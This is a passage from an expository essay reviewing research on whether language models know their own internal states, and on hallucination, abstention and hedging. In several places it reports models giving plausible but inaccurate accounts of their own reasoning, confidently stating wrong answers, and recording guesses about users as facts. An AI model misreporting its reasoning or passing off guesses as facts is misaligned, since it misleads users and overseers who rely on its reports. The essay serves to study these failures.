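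This would make sense if the models relied on familiarity. An unknown name gives little reason for confidence, but a partly known one can activate the same features as a well-known one, as Karpathy's did. Outdated memories may be even harder to detect. If a company replaced its chief executive after a model's training data ended, the model may have learned the old name well. The old name's tokens would be probable, the model's repeated answers would agree and the company's name would be familiar, so all these signals could indicate knowledge.

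## Whether a reasoner knows its own state better than an observer

A reasoner can predict its own success without looking inward. A student who says she won't recognise the capital of Burkina Faso may sense that she never learned it, or she may reason that hardly anyone in her class would know it. In the second case, a classmate could make the same prediction about her. Philosophers say a reasoner has privileged access to its own state if it can know something about that state that an observer with the same outside information could not.

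To test whether a reasoner knows its own state better than an observer does, researchers give both the same evidence, ask both about the reasoner's state and compare their accuracy. If the reasoner does better, it probably used something the observer lacked. If they do equally well, the reasoner may still have introspected, but its accuracy isn't evidence that it did.

The result also depends on how much the observer knows. In the 1986 experiment by Nelson and colleagues, an observer who knew how hard each question was for other people would have predicted the students' performance better than the students did.

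### Explaining one's own choices

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often know the causes of their own behaviour no better than an observer does. In one experiment, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

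In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words and then named examples of various categories. Learning the pair "ocean–moon" made them more likely to name Tide as a detergent. On average, such pairs doubled the share of students who gave the intended answer, from about 10% to 20%. When the researchers asked for their reasons, students hardly ever mentioned the word pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. They had retrieved a real brand from memory but were wrong about what brought it to mind.

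Nisbett and Nancy Bellows compared people's explanations of their own judgments with observers' guesses. Students read a file about a woman applying for a job, rated her on several qualities and said how much various details had influenced each rating. The details included her good looks and a cup of coffee she had spilled, and they varied between students so that the researchers could measure their real effects. Observers who had not read the file guessed what the effects would be.

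The students' explanations closely matched the observers' guesses, and for most of the ratings neither matched the real effects. Both groups were accurate about what had influenced ratings of the woman's intelligence, probably because people share a good theory of what makes someone seem intelligent. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain their behaviour with theories of this kind, whether or not the theories are right. However, the researchers could measure only average effects, so a student who had reacted unusually could have given an accurate explanation that counted as wrong.

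Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues found a more striking failure in 2005, which they called choice blindness. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but on three of the 15 trials used a conjuring trick to hand over the other one. People noticed only 13% of the swaps immediately. Including swaps that people later said they had suspected, the figure was no more than 26%.

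Most people therefore explained a choice they had not made. Some mentioned details, such as earrings, that appeared only in the photograph they had not chosen, so these can't have been their original reasons. Missing the swap is partly a failure to remember a face, but the explanations show how easily people can produce a reason when asked.

### When people's reports are more accurate

Nisbett and Wilson's claim was about the processes that lead to a choice, and they accepted that people know many private facts about themselves, such as what they are attending to or planning. In 1980 K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people's reports can be accurate if they say what they are thinking during a task instead of explaining it afterwards. Someone who multiplies 36 by 24 aloud may say "144" on the way to the answer. An observer who saw only the problem couldn't know that the person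 had started with 36 × 4. But the report doesn't show how the person knew that 6 × 4 is 24.

Careful questioning may help too. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and her colleagues repeated the photograph experiment, but had an interviewer guide people through detailed descriptions of some of their choices. People detected about 80% of the swaps in the choices they had described. The interview may have given them access to how they had chosen, or it may only have strengthened their memory of the face.

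### A model that describes the wrong method

Language models can also give standard explanations that don't match what they did. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used two paths in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add to a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95.

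When the researchers asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. An observer who knew nothing about the model's internal activity would probably have guessed the same. The model's training data contain many explanations of how to carry a digit, but no description of the model's own method, which it learned through gradual changes to its weights. Like the students who explained why they had named Tide, the model gave a plausible account that did not depend on the real cause.

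### Predicting one's own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) directly compared how well models and outside observers predict the models' behavior. The researchers asked a model about the answer it would give to a prompt, such as what its second character would be or whether a number would be even. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning. For example, if it would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", it should give "u" as the second character. The researchers then gave the model the original prompt and checked its prediction against what it produced.

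Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained other models, as observers, on the same number of examples of that behaviour. They tested both on sets of prompts that had not appeared in the training.

| Model whose answers were predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the observer |
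|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Llama predicted its own behavior better than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, and general ability can't explain the difference because GPT-4o was the more capable model. More examples would probably not have helped GPT-4o either, because its accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. For the older GPT-3.5, the advantage of self-prediction was only 0.8 percentage points.

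GPT-4o's predictions about itself changed when its behaviour did, so it had not just memorised a description of itself. Binder and colleagues changed its behaviour by training it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but gave it no new practice in predicting itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old ones 21.7% of the time.

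Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model might compute the answer internally, find its second character and output only that. This would explain why the models couldn't predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, since they can't compute a whole review before producing the first word. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

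Self-simulation gives a model privileged access to the answer it would give, but the model may not know whether that answer would come from a stored fact. A model could simulate "Sweden" for Astrid Lindgren's birthplace in the same way whether it remembered the fact or guessed from her name.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, consider an experiment by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues the best-controlled positive result so far. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between products, such as flats or refrigerators, for 100 imaginary customers. Each customer had random weights for five product features. The models saw 5,000 example choices but never the weights. When the researchers asked how much each feature mattered, the models' reports correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that actually drove their choices. Training on examples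 of accurate reports raised these correlations to 0.74 and 0.75.

This resembles the experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, but shared theories could not help here because the preferences were random. Without this training, the models guessed the weights hardly better than chance. But training might have taught the models a fact about each customer, such as a strong preference for high ceilings, as well as the habit of choosing accordingly. A model would then retrieve that fact when asked, without monitoring any decision. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

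### Acting on confidence without reporting it

Models learn from a vast number of human descriptions of inner life, so they can produce convincing reports about themselves without any self-knowledge. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) therefore judged models by their decisions. He adapted the idea from research on animals, which can show doubt by declining a difficult trial.

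In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model either answers a difficult question or passes it to a teammate whose earlier results it has been shown. The aim is to maximize the team's number of right answers. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should delegate the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman had already tested the models on the same questions, so he could compare their decisions with their earlier answers.

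A model might also pass on a question because it looks hard for anyone. Ackerman corrected for features such as topic, length and, for the science questions, human difficulty ratings. For some models, he also corrected for the models' own estimates of how many college-educated people would know the answer. After these corrections, many models still tended to keep the questions they had answered correctly, but the correlation never exceeded 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions.

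This measure underrates a model that makes good use of a poor signal. Ackerman therefore also compared the decisions with the entropy of the earlier answer probabilities, and the strongest correlation was nearly 0.5. Newer models generally did better, but clues in the question often mattered at least as much as the model's own uncertainty. Several models passed on questions with numerical answers, even though they had done better than average on those questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's score above what either it or its teammate would have achieved alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set and 8.6 on another.

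The models were no better at this on factual questions than on reasoning questions. Ackerman expects people to have a clearer sense of whether they know a fact than of whether they can work something out, but he did not test people. If he is right, models lack an advantage that stored memories give people.

A second game tested whether models know which answer they would give. Ackerman showed a model a question it had answered before, told it the answer had been wrong and asked for a different one, without showing the original answer. To succeed, the model had to work out what it would have said and avoid it. For comparison, he told the model its response had been lost and asked it to choose again. The best models changed their answers about half as often as they should have. For GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, he could rule out several simpler explanations, such as choosing at random, on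 both sets of questions he analysed.

### Injected thoughts

Researchers can check a report about an internal state more directly if they create the state themselves. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) recorded a model's activations on a question about a word, such as "bread", and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then added the difference to the model's activations in a different conversation. The prompt explained that a researcher might inject a thought and asked whether the model detected one, but the text did not reveal the word.

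Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept on about 20% of trials when the concept was injected at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect one. Opus reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own output. The injections also did not make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions.

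The ability was fragile. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injection. He also warns that the model may have made up other parts of its reports, such as its description of the injected thought as overly intense.

Models detect an injected concept more easily than they identify it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with large open models, which detected that something had happened but could not reliably name the concept and tended to name common, concrete things instead. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues also found moderate detection rates with no false alarms. Detection was strongest when models responded in their trained role as assistants, which suggests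 that post-training largely brings out the ability. Lindsey likewise found no net success in models trained only to predict text.

### Words placed in a model's mouth

Lindsey also tested whether models recognise an answer they did not choose. He showed a model a sentence and asked which word came to mind, but filled in the reply himself with a random word such as "bread". He then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. Models usually answered that it was an accident.

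Next, he added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations while it processed the original sentence. Opus 4.1 then often accepted the word as its own and invented a reason why it had come to mind. Adding the pattern after the word had appeared did not have a similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended both on its activity before the reply and on how well the word fitted the conversation.

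This resembles choice blindness, except that the model usually notices the swap. The detection rates aren't comparable, though, because "bread" stands out after an unrelated sentence far more than one face stands out from another. The model also may not have remembered an intention, but used the altered activations to work out again what it would have said, and found that "bread" now seemed likely. Lindsey acknowledges a range of possibilities between remembering the old prediction and calculating a new one.

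### Simpler explanations for self-knowledge

Singh and colleagues argue that an experiment must meet two conditions to show introspection in a strong sense:

- **Privileged access:** the report has to depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone.
- **Second-order computation:** the report has to come from a representation about another internal state, such as "my answer was a guess".

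The second condition is harder to test. Suppose an injection makes a model's activations unusually large, and these large activations directly make the model say that someone has altered them. The report would be accurate and would depend on the internal state, but it would not involve any representation of the model's own thinking. Lindsey set a similar condition for introspection and says he did not directly show that it was met.

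Singh and colleagues first re-examined experiments in which models predict labels based on their own activations. Li Ji-An and colleagues had shown Llama 3.1 8B sentences about everyday behaviour, each with a label that depended on the model's internal activity as it read the sentence. After some examples, the model could predict the labels of new sentences. But the labels might also be predictable from the sentences alone, so Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the numbers that represent the words before the network processes them. With the same number of examples, the classifier predicted the labels at least as accurately as the model did.

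They also created labels from an arbitrary direction in the model's activity, unrelated to the sentences' meaning. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have achieved by always choosing the more common label. This shows that success in the original task did not require introspection. It is weaker evidence that the model had no access to its states, because a person who can report being angry can't report the activity of an arbitrary set of neurons either.

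Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the question of retrieval. They gave models statements that contradicted facts the models knew, such as that the capital of France is Rome. They measured how strongly each model's activity favoured the stored answer and the false one, and asked the model to predict these strengths on a three-level scale. Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B were right 42% to 54% of the time. Singh and colleagues' classifiers, which saw only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", were right 50% to 57% of the time. The comparison favoured the classifiers, which could learn from up to 450 examples while the models had 30. It still shows that the names contained enough information to predict the strengths as well as the models did, perhaps because they indicate how common a fact is.

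Injected thoughts meet the first condition, because the prompt doesn't reveal them. Singh and colleagues tested whether models detect the injection itself or only that something is odd. They added a third kind of trial, in which they used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept but didn't change its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B detected real injections, but they also often reported an injection in these prompt-only trials.

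The researchers then gave the models three answers to choose from: an injection, a manipulated prompt or no intervention. Llama did little better than guessing and favoured "injection", while Qwen favoured "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B also failed this version after largely succeeding in the simpler one. Qwen 2.5 72B hardly ever reported an intervention in any condition, so it didn't reproduce the original effect.

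### What survives the criticism

Singh and colleagues do not conclude that models lack introspection. They could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, and they think researchers could probably train models to tell the two interventions apart. A sense that something is odd can't fully explain why Opus 4.1 sometimes named the right concept, since oddness alone doesn't distinguish "justice" from "bread". But the injection could have just made the model more likely to say that word. The model's internal state would then have affected its report, but the model would not necessarily have been thinking about that state.

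The advantage that Binder and colleagues found is also still evidence of privileged access, at least compared with the observers they trained. In 2025 Siyuan Song and colleagues proposed a stricter test, in which a model has to beat any method an observer could use with the same amount of computing or less. The classifiers that Singh and colleagues trained show how much this matters, since a method that takes very little computing can sometimes do as well as a large model.

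Privileged access may matter more than second-order computation to someone deciding whether to trust an answer. A signal of doubt would be useful even without second-order computation if it gave the user information they couldn't get from the question alone. The models in Ackerman's games seemed to have a weak signal of this kind.

### Who said which word

A model can also know less about its own output than an observer who reads the conversation. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* tested six models: Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion weights, a compressed variant of each, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion, and Llama 4, which uses about 17 billion of its weights at a time. The models read some complete word pairs and supplied the second word of others. When they judged a word's source right after reading or supplying it, they identified their own words 100% of the time.

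In a second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about sources, all in one conversation. In some runs, they received feedback after each response on whether it was correct. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Condition | Own words identified | Supplied words identified |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 38.5% | 76.3% |
| Feedback | 56.7% | 56.5% |
| Average | 47.6% | 66.4% |

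The higher score for supplied words mostly reflects a tendency to label words as supplied. In 376 of 400 runs without feedback, the compressed 27-billion-weight Gemma labelled every one of its own words in the test as supplied. Most models had a d′ near zero without feedback, meaning they barely distinguished the two sources. The exception was Llama 3.3, with a d′ of about 2.0 for the shorter conversations and 1.6 for the longer ones. People in similar experiments also tend to mistake their own words for supplied ones, but they do much better than chance.

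Anyone with the transcript could have scored 100% by looking up who wrote each word. The models should have been able to do the same if the earlier text was still in the context window. The researchers kept the software's default limit on conversation length, so some of that text may have dropped out in longer runs. If it was still there, the models had a record of the source but did not always find and use it. The models were small by the standards of 2026, and larger ones may do better.

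After the delay, models were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong, so their confidence did not help identify mistakes. With feedback, Llama 3.3 became better at telling the sources apart in the shorter conversations, but its confidence had an AUROC of only 0.34, meaning it tended to be more confident when it was wrong. Feedback led the smallest Gemma to systematically swap the sources.

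### Guesses recorded as facts about the user

Confusing sources matters more when a model keeps notes about a person across conversations. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, three facts about each of 150 invented users. The models then did tasks such as choosing a birthday present for the user or describing the user's apartment. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged whether the three facts supported each of the models' claims about the user. A human annotator agreed with it on 95% of 400 sampled claims.

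Between 35% and 49% of claims were either unsupported or based on stereotypes, depending on the model. The average rate across models ranged from 27% to 59% depending on the task. Some tasks almost required invention, such as describing a person's apartment from their job and two hobbies. A user who asks for such a description might reasonably expect guesses, but would still want to know which claims are guesses.

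The models also checked their own claims. Within a single model, these checks separated supported from unsupported claims with an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.83, so they were informative. But the share of claims classified as unsupported varied greatly between models. Qwen3-8B classified only 13% of its claims as unsupported, while the judge classified 48.7% of them that way. Models that reported fewer unsupported claims tended to make more unsupported claims (rank correlation −0.60), although with only 12 models this could be chance. The judge used the same three facts that the models had, and needed no access to their internal states to find unsupported claims they had missed.

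In a small pilot, Sun and colleagues had the models update a written profile of a user over eight rounds of conversation. For nine of the 12 models, the number of inferred attributes grew at a roughly constant rate, typically by 5 to 15 per round. The five models that added the most removed only 0.4% to 5% of their earlier inferences. Two others replaced most of their notes. The pilot used just two invented users and instructed the models to keep earlier attributes, so it may exaggerate how often inferences persist in real products.

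If a user's profile lists "lives alone" without a source, the model cannot distinguish in a later conversation between something the user said and something it inferred. Like a person who remembers a fact but not where it came from, the model can then treat its own guess as the user's statement. Sun and colleagues recommend checking such claims externally. A memory system could make this easier by storing the user's words beside each entry.

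## Whether to answer, abstain or hedge when the signal is weak

A person or model with only a rough sense of whether they know an answer can state it plainly, decline to answer, or hedge with a phrase such as "I think". Language models usually state the answer plainly, even when they would answer differently if asked again. One explanation is that developers grade models in a way that rewards guessing. Another is that the models' signal of doubt is too weak for them to identify which answers to withhold.

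### Tests that give nothing for "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn. The model answered every time, although the changing dates suggest that its intrinsic confidence in each was low.

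Part of their explanation concerns the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They prove that this stage can produce errors even if every statement in the training data is true. Suppose someone uses the model to judge statements, and counts a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If these judgements are often wrong, the model must also generate many false statements. Leaving out some small corrections, the relationship is

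share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of statements misjudged

when half of the judged statements are true and half are false. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't judge a claim about a birthday it has never read. Kalai and colleagues also conclude that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

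Kalai and colleagues also have to explain why later training doesn't teach models to avoid these errors by saying "I don't know". They blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that abstained when unsure would therefore rank below an otherwise identical model that guessed. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave some, but possibly less than it gave a passable answer containing errors.

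Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in each question to answer only if it is more than a certain share t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper's text gives 2, which doesn't match its formula.) A model that answers at 60% confidence then earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average and should abstain. At 85% confidence it earns 0.85 − 0.15 × 3 = 0.4 and should answer.

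| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score at 60% confidence | Average score at 85% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −0.50 |

School examinations such as the American SAT used to penalise wrong answers, and some hallucination tests already do. Kalai and colleagues want to add penalties to the main tests on which developers compete, because a few separate tests won't outweigh dozens that reward guessing. They also want each question to state the confidence threshold for answering. A model can then guess more readily when the penalty for a mistake is small, and researchers can check whether it does.

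Their argument shows what a model should do to maximise its score. They did not run an experiment to see whether changing the scoring changes a model's behaviour, so it is unclear how much of the problem comes from the tests. The penalty also works as intended only if the model estimates p accurately. A model that is 90% confident in a wrong answer will give it at a threshold of 0.75 and lose three points.

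### What abstaining costs

Yona and colleagues, who think the signal is too weak, used their simulated model with an AUROC of 0.71 to work out how many right answers would be lost by abstaining. They drew confidence scores for 25,000 answers, 75% of them right, from two overlapping distributions, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. They then calibrated the scores almost perfectly so that poor calibration couldn't affect the result. When they raised the confidence needed to answer enough to cut wrong answers from 25% to 5% of all questions, the model also withheld 52% of its right answers.

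For 100 questions, the result looks like this:

| Policy | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Answer only above the threshold | 36 | 5 | 59 |

Of the 59 withheld answers, 39 were right. The model suppressed about two right answers for every wrong one.

Yona and colleagues calculate that the loss would still be about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found in published work, and would fall below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. They argue that companies won't accept such losses and so release models that answer nearly everything. Results from SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, fit this account. Most leading models declined few questions and made many errors, while the more cautious ones gave fewer right answers.

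Yona and colleagues also cite an attempt to train models to confess misbehaviour. The models learned to admit deliberate violations of safety rules, but the training did not help them admit hallucinations, perhaps because the models had not detected them. Other studies they cite found that long reasoning before an answer often leads to more hallucinations and less abstention. Yona and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards finishing an answer. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about tests.

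Both explanations can be true. A penalty for errors changes how confident a model must be before it answers, and a better signal reduces the number of right answers it withholds out of caution. If the tests are the main problem, models should be able to make far fewer errors once developers penalise errors, without withholding many right answers.

### Recent models on a test that penalises errors

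*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test released in November 2025, penalises errors. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score runs from −100 to 100 and is in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Abstaining scores zero, so the penalty for a wrong answer is the one that Kalai and colleagues propose for a confidence threshold of 0.5.

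At first, the best score was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus, and only three of the tested models scored above zero. Artificial Analysis (2025), which runs the test, attributed the lead of Anthropic's models to a low hallucination rate and the high rankings of OpenAI's and xAI's models mainly to how much they knew. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 43, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page.

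In October the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores. In early November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. It also gave Fable's accuracy, 68%, which was the highest of any model, and Carbon's hallucination rate, 11%. The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model didn't get right on which it gave a wrong answer, instead of a partial answer or none. These figures are enough to work out roughly what each model did:

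| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 |

Fable gave more correct answers but also made more than four times as many errors. It would rank first on an ordinary test without penalties, but far behind with a penalty of 3 per error. It might have declined more questions, though, if it had been told that errors would be penalized so heavily.

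The test doesn't show how many of the answers Carbon withheld would have been right. If Carbon would have got 75% right by answering everything, like the simulated model, it gave up about 22% of its right answers to bring its errors below 5%, less than the 28% that Yona and colleagues calculated for an AUROC of 0.85. If it would have got fewer than 75% right, it gave up even less. Carbon may therefore have a better signal than the older models in the studies Yona and colleagues reviewed. The mix of questions may also have helped, since a model can separate very obscure facts from familiar ones more easily than it can spot errors among equally obscure facts.

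A low hallucination rate alone is weak evidence of how useful a model is. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rate in November, 4%, but it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, because otherwise its net score would have put it among the top three. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in September, 1%, and must have abstained on nearly every question it couldn't answer correctly. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called Carbon the least likely to hallucinate, but Carbon had the best net score, not the lowest hallucination rate.

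Companies also report on their own models' hallucinations, but these reports are harder to compare. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from Google's documents on Argon that hallucinations were down. He also complained that Google sometimes picked the older model and the measure for its comparisons so that Argon always won.

The change that Kalai and colleagues wanted has begun in at least one prominent ranking. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on the new version's 3,000 questions counts for 10% of the company's overall index of model intelligence, and avoiding hallucinations counts for another 5%. With these weights, answering one more question would raise the index of a model with Carbon's results only if the model was at least about 58% sure of its answer. Most of the index still comes from other tests.

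### Matching words to confidence

A model that can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones could still express how uncertain it is, which Yona and colleagues call faithful uncertainty. If a model answers 60% of some set of questions correctly, abstaining on the whole set would withhold the correct answers too. A suitable hedge would give the user an answer that is more likely right than wrong, with a warning to check it. Yona and colleagues define a hallucination as a confident error, so a properly hedged mistake doesn't count as one.

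To measure faithfulness, researchers first ask the model the same question k times and count how often the new answers contradict a claim A from its original response:

confidence(A) = 1 − (number of contradicting answers) / k

They then estimate the claim's decisiveness, which is the probability a reader would give to the claim on the basis of its wording alone. In practice, another language model makes this estimate. The faithfulness of a response with n claims is

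faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) Σ |decisiveness(Aᵢ) − confidence(Aᵢ)|

Suppose a model writes about an obscure novelist, "I think she was born in Malmö. Her first book came out in 1931." Asked again ten times, it contradicts the birthplace three times and the date six times, so its confidence is 0.7 in the birthplace and 0.4 in the date. If a reader would give the hedged birthplace a probability of 0.65 and the plain date 0.95, the gaps between the reader's probabilities and the model's confidence are 0.05 and 0.55. The average gap is 0.30, and subtracting it from 1 gives the response a faithfulness of 0.70. Most of the gap comes from the date, which the model should have hedged more than the birthplace.

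A model that is usually confident could do well on this measure by always sounding certain. Yona and colleagues therefore average faithfulness over equally spaced levels of confidence, so that rare cases of doubt count as much as common cases of certainty. They report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, which is only somewhat better than the 0.5 a model would get by always sounding completely certain.

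However, the averaged score can reward uniform hedging. By the same formula, a model that gave every claim a decisiveness of 0.5 would score 0.75, because its wording would differ from its confidence by 0.25 on average. It would beat current models even though users couldn't tell from its hedges which claims to doubt. Yona and colleagues reject uniform hedging for this reason, but to detect it, researchers would need to report whether decisiveness rises with confidence, alongside the score.

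A model might also use hedges consistently but with its own meanings. If it always wrote "perhaps" when it was 90% confident, a user could learn to read "perhaps" as 90%. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. For each model and phrase, they averaged the model's intrinsic confidence in the sentences where it used that phrase. They then checked how well this average predicted its confidence in new sentences containing the same phrase.

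The predictions were off by 0.08 to 0.16 within one set of questions, depending on the model, and by 0.12 to 0.29 on other sets. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a user who had learned what its hedges meant in one subject could easily misread them in another. Different phrases also tended to go with similar levels of confidence, which makes prediction easier and the low errors of the Gemini 3 models less impressive.

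For most models, the phrases ranked in a similar order from one set of questions to another. But much of this consistency came from sentences with no hedge, which Liu and Cohan had counted as another kind of phrase. When they left these out, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Users of those two models can learn something from whether there is a hedge, but not much from whether it is "probably" or "possibly".

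### Confident, consistent and wrong

Even if a model's wording were perfectly faithful to its intrinsic confidence, it would not hedge an error it makes every time, such as naming Sydney as Australia's capital, because its confidence in that answer would be 1. Yona and colleagues accept this, call such errors honest mistakes, and think only better knowledge can remove them.

Faithful uncertainty therefore helps less when more of a model's errors are consistent. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 75 right. If asked repeatedly, it would give the same answer every time to 60 of those 75 and to 10 of the 25 it gets wrong. If it hedges all its other answers, the user sees 70 confident answers, of which 60 are right, and 30 hedged ones, of which 15 are right. Hedging cuts the number of confident errors from 25 to 10, and the user still sees every right answer. But one in seven of the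 confident answers is wrong, and the user can't tell which ones from the wording.

Yona and colleagues say that "I am confident" from a faithful model means that it would probably give the same answer again. People will usually take those words to mean that the answer is probably true. But a faithful model can also sound confident about a common misconception or an outdated fact, because it gives the same wrong answer each time. The problem may get worse if later training makes a model's answers more consistent but no more accurate, since a faithful model would then express more confidence. A company could reduce the problem by also checking how often consistent answers are right in each subject, and by training the model to soften its claims in subjects where they are often wrong.

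Yona and colleagues consider their goal more achievable than perfect knowledge of the truth, because the information a model needs to determine its own confidence is inside the model. But the model may not be able to use that information. A model that answers only once has to estimate how consistent its answers would be without seeing the others. The self-prediction experiments by Binder and colleagues suggest that models can sometimes do this for short answers, but far from perfectly. A model might instead learn a simple rule, such as hedging whenever a name is rare. Yona and colleagues warn of this, and want experiments that change a model's internal state to see whether its hedges change too.

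A model that can search the web can look up an answer instead of answering from memory, abstaining or hedging. Yona and colleagues argue that an estimate of its own uncertainty still matters, because without one it will search for answers it could have given correctly from memory, or fail to search when it should. It also has to choose between a page and its memory when they conflict. Kalai and colleagues add that searching doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since a model that finds nothing still scores higher on most tests if it guesses than if it abstains.

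### How people respond to hedges, numbers and explanations

Hedging helps only if people notice it. In 2025 Mark Steyvers and his colleagues showed people language models' answers to test questions, with the models' explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. When they read the explanations that models normally write, people overestimated the answers' accuracy. The models' internal confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than people's judgments did. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate.

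Steyvers and his colleagues then changed the wording of the explanations to match the models' confidence. People's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So the models had useful information that their usual explanations had not conveyed.

The wording of a hedge also matters. In a 2024 study by Sunnie Kim and her colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with the help of what looked like an AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with words such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more of the questions right. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

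People also seem to treat an answer with no hedge as a confident one. Kaitlyn Zhou and her colleagues found in 2024 that people relied heavily on models' answers with or without words of certainty. They also found that the raters whose scores companies use to train models tended to mark down text that expressed uncertainty. This gives developers another reason to release models that sound sure. Yona and colleagues reply that hedges don't have to be intrusive, since a model can flag a single date or line of code instead of qualifying everything it writes.

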